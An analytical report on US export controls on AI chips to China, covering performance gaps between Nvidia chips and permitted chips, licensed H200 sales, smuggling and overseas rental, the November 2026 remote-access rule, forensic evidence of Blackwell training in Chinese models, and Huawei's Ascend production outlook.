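| Late 2026 | Rubin (140,000) | H200 (15,832) | 8.8 |

The gap has changed abruptly. The October 2023 rule raised it from 1.0 to 6.7 without any improvement in American chips. New chips then more than tripled it while the performance limits stayed the same. The actual changes were even more uneven than these figures, because the H20 itself needed a licence from April 2025.

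President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia's Rubin chip has since made the gap between the best chip and the best permitted chip 2.5 times as large.

Another such decision could shrink the gap just as suddenly. If the US government allowed the B300, the gap with Rubin would be 2.5. CNAS expects American chipmakers to use the H200 decision to press for exports of stronger chips. For now, Blackwell and Rubin remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, but this does not change the table, which covers permitted chips whether or not they are delivered. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary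 Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying it still bases its licensing on the January rule.

Between mid-2023 and late 2026, the TPP of the best permitted Nvidia chip did not increase, while that of the best American chip rose almost ninefold. Whether someone claims the controls have tightened or loosened often depends on which two rows of the table they compare.

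### Which ratio suits training, and which suits inference?

The number format that determines TPP differs between chips. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, which is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed rather than the usual two times. The next table separates the formats and adds memory bandwidth and link speed. Nvidia lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4,800 GB/s.

| Property | B300 / H200 | Rubin / H200 | B300 / H20 | Rubin / H20 |
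|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.5 | 8.8 | 23.6 | 59 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.3 | 4.0 | 15 | 27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.3 | 8.8 | 15 | 59 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, against 8-bit on the permitted chip | 7.1 | 17.7 | 47 | 118 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The arithmetic ratios are most relevant to training, but developers can use 4-bit arithmetic for only part of a training run. Training makes many small corrections to the parameters, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding can easily erase those corrections. DeepSeek's training of V3 showed that 8 bits can be enough for most of the multiplications, though some sensitive parts need 16. The B300's realistic training advantage over the H200 is therefore closer to 2.3 times than to 3.5.

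For Rubin, it lies between 4.0 and 8.8. Suppose that a training run does 80% of its operations at 8 bits and 20% at 16 bits, and that both chips run at their peak speeds. A trillion operations then take

- H200: 0.8/1,979 + 0.2/989.5 ≈ 0.000606 seconds
- Rubin: 0.8/17,500 + 0.2/4,000 ≈ 0.0000957 seconds

Rubin is 6.3 times as fast as an H200. The 16-bit operations are only a fifth of the work but take more than half of Rubin's time, so moving more of the training to 8 bits speeds up Rubin more than an H200. The gap approaches 8.8 times for a developer who can do nearly all the training in 8 bits, and falls to 4.0 times for one who needs 16 bits throughout.

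Memory bandwidth is the better predictor of how fast a chip writes answers. An H200 takes 14.6 milliseconds to fetch the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and Rubin takes 3.6. Storing the parameters at 4 bits halves the time on both chips, so the ratio stays at 4.0. The H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, so Rubin is only 4.8 times as fast as the H20 at this task.

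Arithmetic speed matters more when chips read long prompts or serve many users at once. 4-bit numbers are also more useful for this work than for training, because the model's parameters no longer change. The H200 has no units for 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert 4-bit numbers to a longer format before multiplying them. Where a model tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin can perform 17.7 times as many operations per second as an H200 can at 8 bits. TPP shows only half that difference because it counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. TPP can therefore understate the gap for inference as well as overstate it for training.

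Nvidia's performance claims only partly match these ratios. Nvidia projects that a Rubin system could train a very large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many chips as a GB200 system, which is close to the 3.5-fold difference in 4-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia also claims that Rubin cuts the cost of each token to a tenth, which exceeds the improvement in any single property in the table. The cost claim concerns one model and a setting with very fast responses, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. It still suggests that improvements in memory, links and arithmetic can reinforce one another in a complete system.

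### How long could the gap keep growing?

The long-run trend in chip speed closely matches recent growth in TPP but overestimates growth in 16-bit speed. At the long-run rate of 68.7% a year, a chip's speed would rise by a factor of 8.1 in four years. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, TPP rose by a factor of 8.8, but 16-bit speed rose by a factor of only 4.0, or about 42% a year. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 5.7, or about 55% a year, much faster than its long-run rate. It also grew faster than 16-bit speed, although arithmetic speed usually grows faster than memory bandwidth.

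Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends in their study will continue. They argue much of the progress came from short-term solutions, such as using fewer bits and putting several pieces of silicon in one package. The B300 uses both. Each of its two pieces of silicon performs just 14% more 16-bit operations per second than the H100's single one. Most of the B300's remaining advantage in TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers can't keep halving the length of numbers, and larger packages cost more to make.

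The gap may also grow unevenly over the next few years. Epoch AI expects the Rubin Ultra that Nvidia sells in 2028 to have one to two times Rubin's 4-bit speed, with a central estimate of 38,000 trillion operations per second. At that estimate, its TPP would be 9.6 times the H200's, only slightly above Rubin's 8.8 times. Epoch AI attributes some of the uncertainty to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which has led Nvidia to consider versions with less of it. However, Nvidia also plans to introduce a new chip family, Feynman, in 2028. Epoch AI expects Feynman to stack layers of processing silicon, which could raise performance sharply again.

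Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their ratios assuming that the controls work and that no company beyond the controls' reach sells comparable chips. They do not expect these conditions to last long, and they consider continued investment in innovation a more promising way to stay ahead.

Their historical example, Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, is a weak precedent for AI chips because chips improve much faster. If spinning machines improved by, for illustration, 3% a year, a manufacturer who obtained a ten-year-old design would face competitors whose machines were only 1.3 times as good. If chips improve by 36% a year, the lower of the two estimates above, a buyer ten years behind would face competitors whose chips were 22 times as good. Technology can therefore spread abroad, as it did from Britain, but arrive too late to be competitive.

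But rapid improvement does not by itself widen the gap. If the best chips improve by 68.7% a year and a follower always stays three years behind, the gap stays at a factor of 4.8. A fixed ceiling on permitted chips can widen the gap, because the follower falls another year behind every year. This holds only while Chinese developers can't get better chips elsewhere.

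## How much American compute reaches Chinese developers?

The H200 is the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may legally buy, but they also use smuggled American chips and rent others in data centres abroad. Smuggling and renting have probably supplied far more compute than the licensed sales of 2026, and they appear to have given some developers chips much more powerful than the H200.

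### What the January 2026 rule allows

The January 2026 rule caps H200 sales to China at 50% of American volume and requires tests at an American laboratory. The US government also collects a 25% charge. Nvidia must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. It must also screen buyers for military links and describe how those buyers check remote users of the chips.

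The testing requirement helps the government collect the charge. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200's processor, so the finished chips could otherwise go to China without passing through the United States. Because they must enter the country for testing, the government can tax them as imports. CNAS suggests this may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

CNAS considers most of the safeguards unenforceable. Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another or give it remote access. The rule relies on customers such as Alibaba to screen and report their own users, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

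The 50% cap still leaves room for a very large number of chips. CNAS estimated in January 2026 that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s:

- Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. CNAS assumes that 2 million of them were H200s, which customers began to deploy only in the second quarter of 2024.
- AMD's sales of the MI325X add the equivalent of 97,000 H200s.
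- About 85% of the total, or 1.8 million, went to users in the United States, and half of that is roughly 890,000.

The result is approximate because the 85% is the American share of AI computing capacity outside China in early 2025, not a count of H200 sales. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated a similar range, 787,000 to one million H200s, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). CNAS expects the cap to stay near its present level because American customers now buy newer chips. If the government also licensed H100s and other AMD chips that meet the performance limits, the total could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

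CNAS estimates that the cap nearly equals all the computing capacity OpenAI had deployed by the end of 2025. But many Chinese companies would share that amount, while OpenAI can devote its capacity to its own models.

### Do H200s for China displace newer chips?

IFP also examined whether Nvidia could meet the condition on American supply, which depends on whether the chips already exist. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and few customers outside China wanted them. Combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP therefore found only weak evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American buyers. A lower price might change that, since Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to Chinese customers for $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets.

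New H200s are a different matter, because they compete with newer chips for processor manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, all of which were sold out for much or all of 2026. The most direct conflict is over memory. Nvidia uses the same type of memory stack in the H200 and in the B200, a Blackwell chip, with six stacks in an H200 and eight in a B200. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore supply 75,000 B200s. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the ratio of lost to exported computing power is

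(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

By this calculation, American customers lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March 2026, enough to delay roughly 190,000 B200s.

The calculation assumes that memory makers could not increase their output and that Nvidia would have used all the memory for B200s. IFP has some evidence for the second assumption. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March while waiting for Chinese import approval, it reportedly moved the capacity to Rubin chips for American customers. However, 190,000 B200s are only about 5% of the 3.6 million Blackwells that Nvidia reportedly had on order in late 2025. China has much less compute, so the same H200s could raise its total by a larger percentage than they reduce the American total. Exports can therefore narrow the total compute gap even when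 the United States loses more compute than China gains.

### What happened to the licensed chips

Beijing was a bigger obstacle than the American cap. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS suggests several possible motives, including gaining leverage before a summit with President Trump and sustaining demand for Huawei's chips. Chinese companies were eager to buy H200s and, according to IFP, had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

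In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had obtained Chinese approvals and would restart production. The US government eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Yet about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in the Financial Express.

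Nvidia's accounts also suggest modest deliveries. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If that was all from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them, a tenth of what CNAS thought the cap would allow. But the revenue covers every licensed Hopper product, including the H20, and Nvidia has not published a breakdown. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

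On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the unexplained halt in shipments and said the company had left licensed Hopper products out of its sales forecast. Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had resigned a week earlier amid a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's Chinese business. An analyst quoted by CBS News thought the company wanted to reassure regulators.

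Nvidia's halt to licensed H200 shipments probably had little immediate effect on Chinese developers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already largely refused to accept H200s, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The licences remain legally possible, so Nvidia could resume shipments if both governments and its board wanted them.

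### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling indirectly. Mahadik (2026), in The Indian Express, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers who disguised where shipments were going brought roughly two million advanced chips into China over 2024 and 2025. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Neither article explains the method or gives a range, so the estimate is hard to assess.

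Two million is a very high number, nearly half of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But smugglers may also have brought in older chips, Blackwells and other makers' products. The mix affects the total compute, because an A100 has less than a third of an H100's TPP.

Mahadik cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, which he equates with up to 1.5 million chips. His conversion assumes one kilowatt per chip, but an H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or fewer Blackwells, which use more power. The estimates from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may also cover different periods. Nvidia has dismissed some reports of smuggling as "far-fetched".

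In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official declined to explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, later claimed that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, had acquired servers with GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems combine Blackwell chips with the company's own general-purpose processor.

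### Renting chips in other countries

Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand. That was a different kind of accusation, because many companies believed renting chips abroad was legal. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had prohibited exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China. But it had also advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to its customer. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Blackwells and rent them to a Chinese developer.

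Demand for chips in Southeast Asia rose quickly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). Mahadik cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

That estimate is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese companies rent, because some of the chips serve customers from other countries and smugglers may have taken others to China. Chinese companies also rent chips outside Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported a clearer example, 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in July 2026 that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

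There is no reliable total for rented compute, but a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that Chinese developers got much more compute by renting it than through licensed sales. Jefferies estimated that new US restrictions on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, The Vanguard reported. Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have brought in about $10 billion a year. However, the forecast may include sales unrelated to Chinese customers, and Kress expected no loss of revenue because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

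Rental and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. The US and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia representatives have inspected them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule to restrict compute rental. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though the bureau is still collecting public comments until 19 January 2027.

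Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit covers companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, and any company whose ultimate parent is based there. It takes far fewer newer chips than H100s to reach the threshold. The National Law Review analysis puts the number at 334 B200s or 223 B300s, and by the same arithmetic, 86 Rubin chips would exceed it.

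The threshold is low for a company that wants to train leading models. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would have at least 108 times the threshold's TPP. But a cluster below the threshold can still do useful work. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had 2.7 times the threshold's TPP and finished the run in 54 days. At the same efficiency, a cluster just below the threshold would have taken about five months.

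Splitting the work among several sites does not avoid the limit, because the bureau adds up the chips in data centres that share resources or workloads. The limit would therefore still apply to training methods that need very little communication between sites, such as DiLoCo, if the sites worked on the same model. A customer could still rent small, unconnected clusters but couldn't combine them for one large training run.

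Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's checks on the companies that rent from it, including who owns or controls those companies. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so.

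The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

American companies have no similar exemption from the limit on remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Under the exemption, an American operator in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, but it still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

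The main exemption from the remote-access limit is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. For example, ByteDance could rent chips abroad only to choose which videos TikTok users see, as long as someone reports the arrangement to the bureau. It could not use the exemption to train a chatbot, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

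A much larger gap is that the new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. Chinese companies can rent those chips unless another rule prevents it. The bureau will also review applications for foreign data centres case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to direct sales of Blackwells, so how much compute the rule removes will depend on the licences the bureau grants.

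The bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the bureau supported that would have given it explicit power over cloud computing. WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows every part of the rule. The bureau argues that the 2023 restriction always covered some rentals, and that exporters therefore already needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, which will surprise many given its earlier advice on cloud services.

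### China's response and the Shenzhen meeting

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. One possibility was to restrict the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and other industries. China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

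President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations and to cooperate more on AI. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither China's official account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details.

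The meeting did not change the rule or the licensing policy. Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when those chips were no longer the most advanced. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that after returning to Washington he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although he warned that China would then make its own. If the US government followed this approach, the performance limit on chips sold to China would rise from time to time but stay well below the best American chips.

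### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

US officials had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips but had published no technical evidence. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, tried to supply some. Its report, revised on 12 November 2026, examines the published parameters of open-weight models for traces of the chips used to train them.

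Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequences. PyTorch, the most common software for this, divides the work among many small processes called threads. Each thread fills one position, skips ahead by the total number of threads and fills another. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, a thread that fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads puts the same numbers at positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40.

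The number of threads depends on the chip's processor cores. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. That gives each group of chips a different spacing:

- Hopper chips such as the H100, H800 and H200: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336
- B200 and B300: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104
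- GB200 and GB300: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296

Training changes most of the starting values, but some stay the same. A model's vocabulary can include tokens that never appear in its training data, so training may leave their parameters unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, then tested the matches on parameters he had kept out of the search.

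The matches are far too strong to be coincidence. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in such a large search would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, while the strongest matches for the six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct every time.

The DeepSeek results are the most convincing because DePue checked them on physical chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's parameters exactly, and another 16 rows were very similar. An H100 failed to reproduce them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s.

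DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match Nvidia's Blackwell B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match the GB200 or GB300, which also use Blackwell chips. All six models appeared in or after April 2026. The latest models DePue examined from other leading Chinese developers, namely Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, still match the older Hopper chips.

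The only other explanation DePue found is a specially configured AMD chip. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and a developer could switch off enough of them to imitate a Blackwell layout. DePue used small numerical differences to rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five. He found no ordinary reason to configure the chip that way.

A bigger limitation is that the traces show only which chip created the starting values. That step takes very little time compared with training, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. The report says the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). The inference is plausible because developers have little reason to use scarce Blackwells for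 this step alone. But the traces do not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law, since a smuggled B300 in Inner Mongolia would leave the same pattern as a rented one in Malaysia.

The estimates of how many chips the developers used are much weaker. According to the Russian article, DePue's calculations imply about 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five largest runs together. The article values the hardware for all five at more than $500 million. But at $70,000 per chip, the price Mahadik attributes to the report, 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, and those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone would cost $525 million. The counts also depend on assumptions about training time, efficiency and the amount of data, and the report describes them as uncertain.

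Outside confirmation is limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), the public code covered only five sets of parameters in mid-November and omitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and nobody outside the group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

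### How far is the legal ceiling from the hardware in use?

If DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained on Blackwells, their best chips had roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times the TPP of the H200. The advantage over legally available chips was even larger when some of these models were in training. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and the report estimates that the Pro version took two to three months to train, so few if any H200s could have reached China legally in time. The best chip designed to comply with the earlier limits was the H20, and the Blackwells had 15 to 24 times its TPP.

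The ceiling overstates the quantity of chips, because China received far fewer H200s than the rule allowed. The table converts the available figures into H100-equivalents by TPP. The rows cover different periods and partly overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Source of compute | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under the January 2026 cap, as estimated by CNAS | 850,000 H200s, plus AMD chips | about 890,000 |
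| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000, if all were H200s at $27,000 | about 89,000 |
| Smuggling in 2024 and 2025, from Epoch AI's estimate | about 2 million | 630,000 if all were A100s, 2 million if all were H100s |
| ByteDance's chips in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 82,000 to 127,000 |
| The five largest Blackwell training runs | about 12,000 Blackwells | 27,000 to 42,000 |

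ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia alone may provide as much computing power as all the chips Nvidia sold to China under licence in that quarter. A developer would not need a large share of China's total compute for training runs of the estimated size, provided it could get several thousand powerful chips in one place.

American hardware also remains hard to replace. Epoch AI (2026) judges from Chinese job advertisements that developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

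The legal gap of 8.8 between Rubin and the H200 therefore applies to Chinese companies that still train on H100s, H800s or H200s. For those with access to Blackwells, the gap is only 2.5 to 3.9. The new rule could leave more companies with the larger gap if the bureau refuses licences to foreign data centres, but it can't remove Blackwells that smugglers have already brought into China.

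## Can Chinese-made chips close the gap by 2030?

Chinese developers would have little reason to smuggle or rent Blackwells if they could buy comparable chips at home. The main alternative to Nvidia's chips is the Ascend line from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Ascends are improving, but each one is much weaker than Nvidia's chips, and Huawei makes far fewer of them. Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia in either performance or volume by 2030.

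Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. The gap in total computing power is the product of two smaller gaps:

- Number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9
- Computing power of the average chip: (23 ÷ 5.9) ÷ (0.88 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.6
- Total: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

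Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it would be only 6%.

### Is the gap per chip growing or shrinking?

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion and its Rubin chip 35,000 trillion. Epoch AI therefore projected that the gap would grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold by 2027. *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had already put the gap at about fivefold in late 2025 and forecast a 17-fold gap for the second half of 2027. Both forecasts relied on the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

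Huawei has since moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to its September press release, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). The chip should be twice as fast as the 950, which would halve the gap with Rubin to a factor of 8.8. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is double what observers expected.

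The 960DT would also have a TPP of about 16,000, just above the H200's. Its announced memory bandwidth is 9,600 GB/s, twice the H200's. If Huawei delivers it on time, Chinese developers who are allowed to buy H200s will soon gain little extra performance per chip, although they could still get more chips and better software.

An earlier study for Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), was more favourable about China's progress, finding that the gap had narrowed from about 10 in 2018 to 3 in 2025. The table shows how the answer depends on the chips and number format compared.

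| Chips compared | Time | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Western / best Chinese chip | 2018 | 16-bit speed | about 10 |
| B200 / Ascend 910C | Mid-2025 | 16-bit speed | 3.0 |
| B300 / Ascend 910C | Late 2025 | TPP | 4.7 |
| B300 / Ascend 950 | 2026 | 4-bit speed | 6.8 |
| Rubin / Ascend 950 | Late 2026 | 4-bit or 8-bit speed | 17.5 |
| Rubin / Ascend 960DT | Early 2027, if on schedule | 8-bit speed | 8.8 |
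| Rubin Ultra / Ascend 960 | 2028, Epoch AI's projection | 4-bit speed | 9 to 18 |

Part of the difference comes from the number format, because Blablová and Rahman compared 16-bit speeds and so left out Nvidia's gains at 4 bits.

A more important reason is that the 910C was only partly Chinese-made. Taiwan's TSMC illicitly made nearly three million silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and many of them reportedly went into the 910C. Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950, which has a TPP of 8,000, a third lower than the 910C's 12,032. The gap therefore narrowed up to 2025 partly because of Taiwanese manufacturing that Huawei can no longer easily use.

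Huawei says it will double computing power again with each of its next two chips, the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. That would be an eightfold increase over the 950 in about three years. Nvidia's chips would improve 4.8-fold in that time at the long-run rate of 68.7% a year, so the gap would fall from 17.5 times to about 10.5 times. Epoch AI is less optimistic and expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

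### Memory limits production now

Huawei's output currently depends on how much HBM it can get. To make HBM, a manufacturer produces ordinary memory dies, thins them, cuts vertical connections through them and stacks them, often eight or twelve high. A single bad layer or connection can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. In Epoch AI's model, a smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much.

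Until now, Huawei has mostly used foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remainder in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that few of the chips Huawei produces that year will depend on Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory | 750,000 |
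| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1,600 GB/s, less than half an H100's. Huawei therefore recommends the 950PR for processing prompts and for recommender systems, and the 950DT, with 4,000 GB/s, for generating answers and for training.

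Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT will start processing 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies) for HBM each month by the end of 2026, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% over that period as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The model allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip.

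Huawei would then produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The gap in total production is the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in how much computing power each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The 2026 gap is much larger here than the 26-fold gap above because this calculation leaves out stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. China's HBM shortage is projected to ease considerably by 2028, but Nvidia's chips do far more with the same amount of memory. The projections are uncertain, though even the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei leaves it more than 20 times behind.

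The early launch of the 960DT does little to change this. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 960 doubles the computing power and memory capacity of the 950. If memory is the bottleneck, a given supply of memory is enough for half as many 960s as 950DTs with 144 gigabytes, so their combined computing power is the same.

Smuggling HBM could raise Huawei's output even more. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. But Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price.

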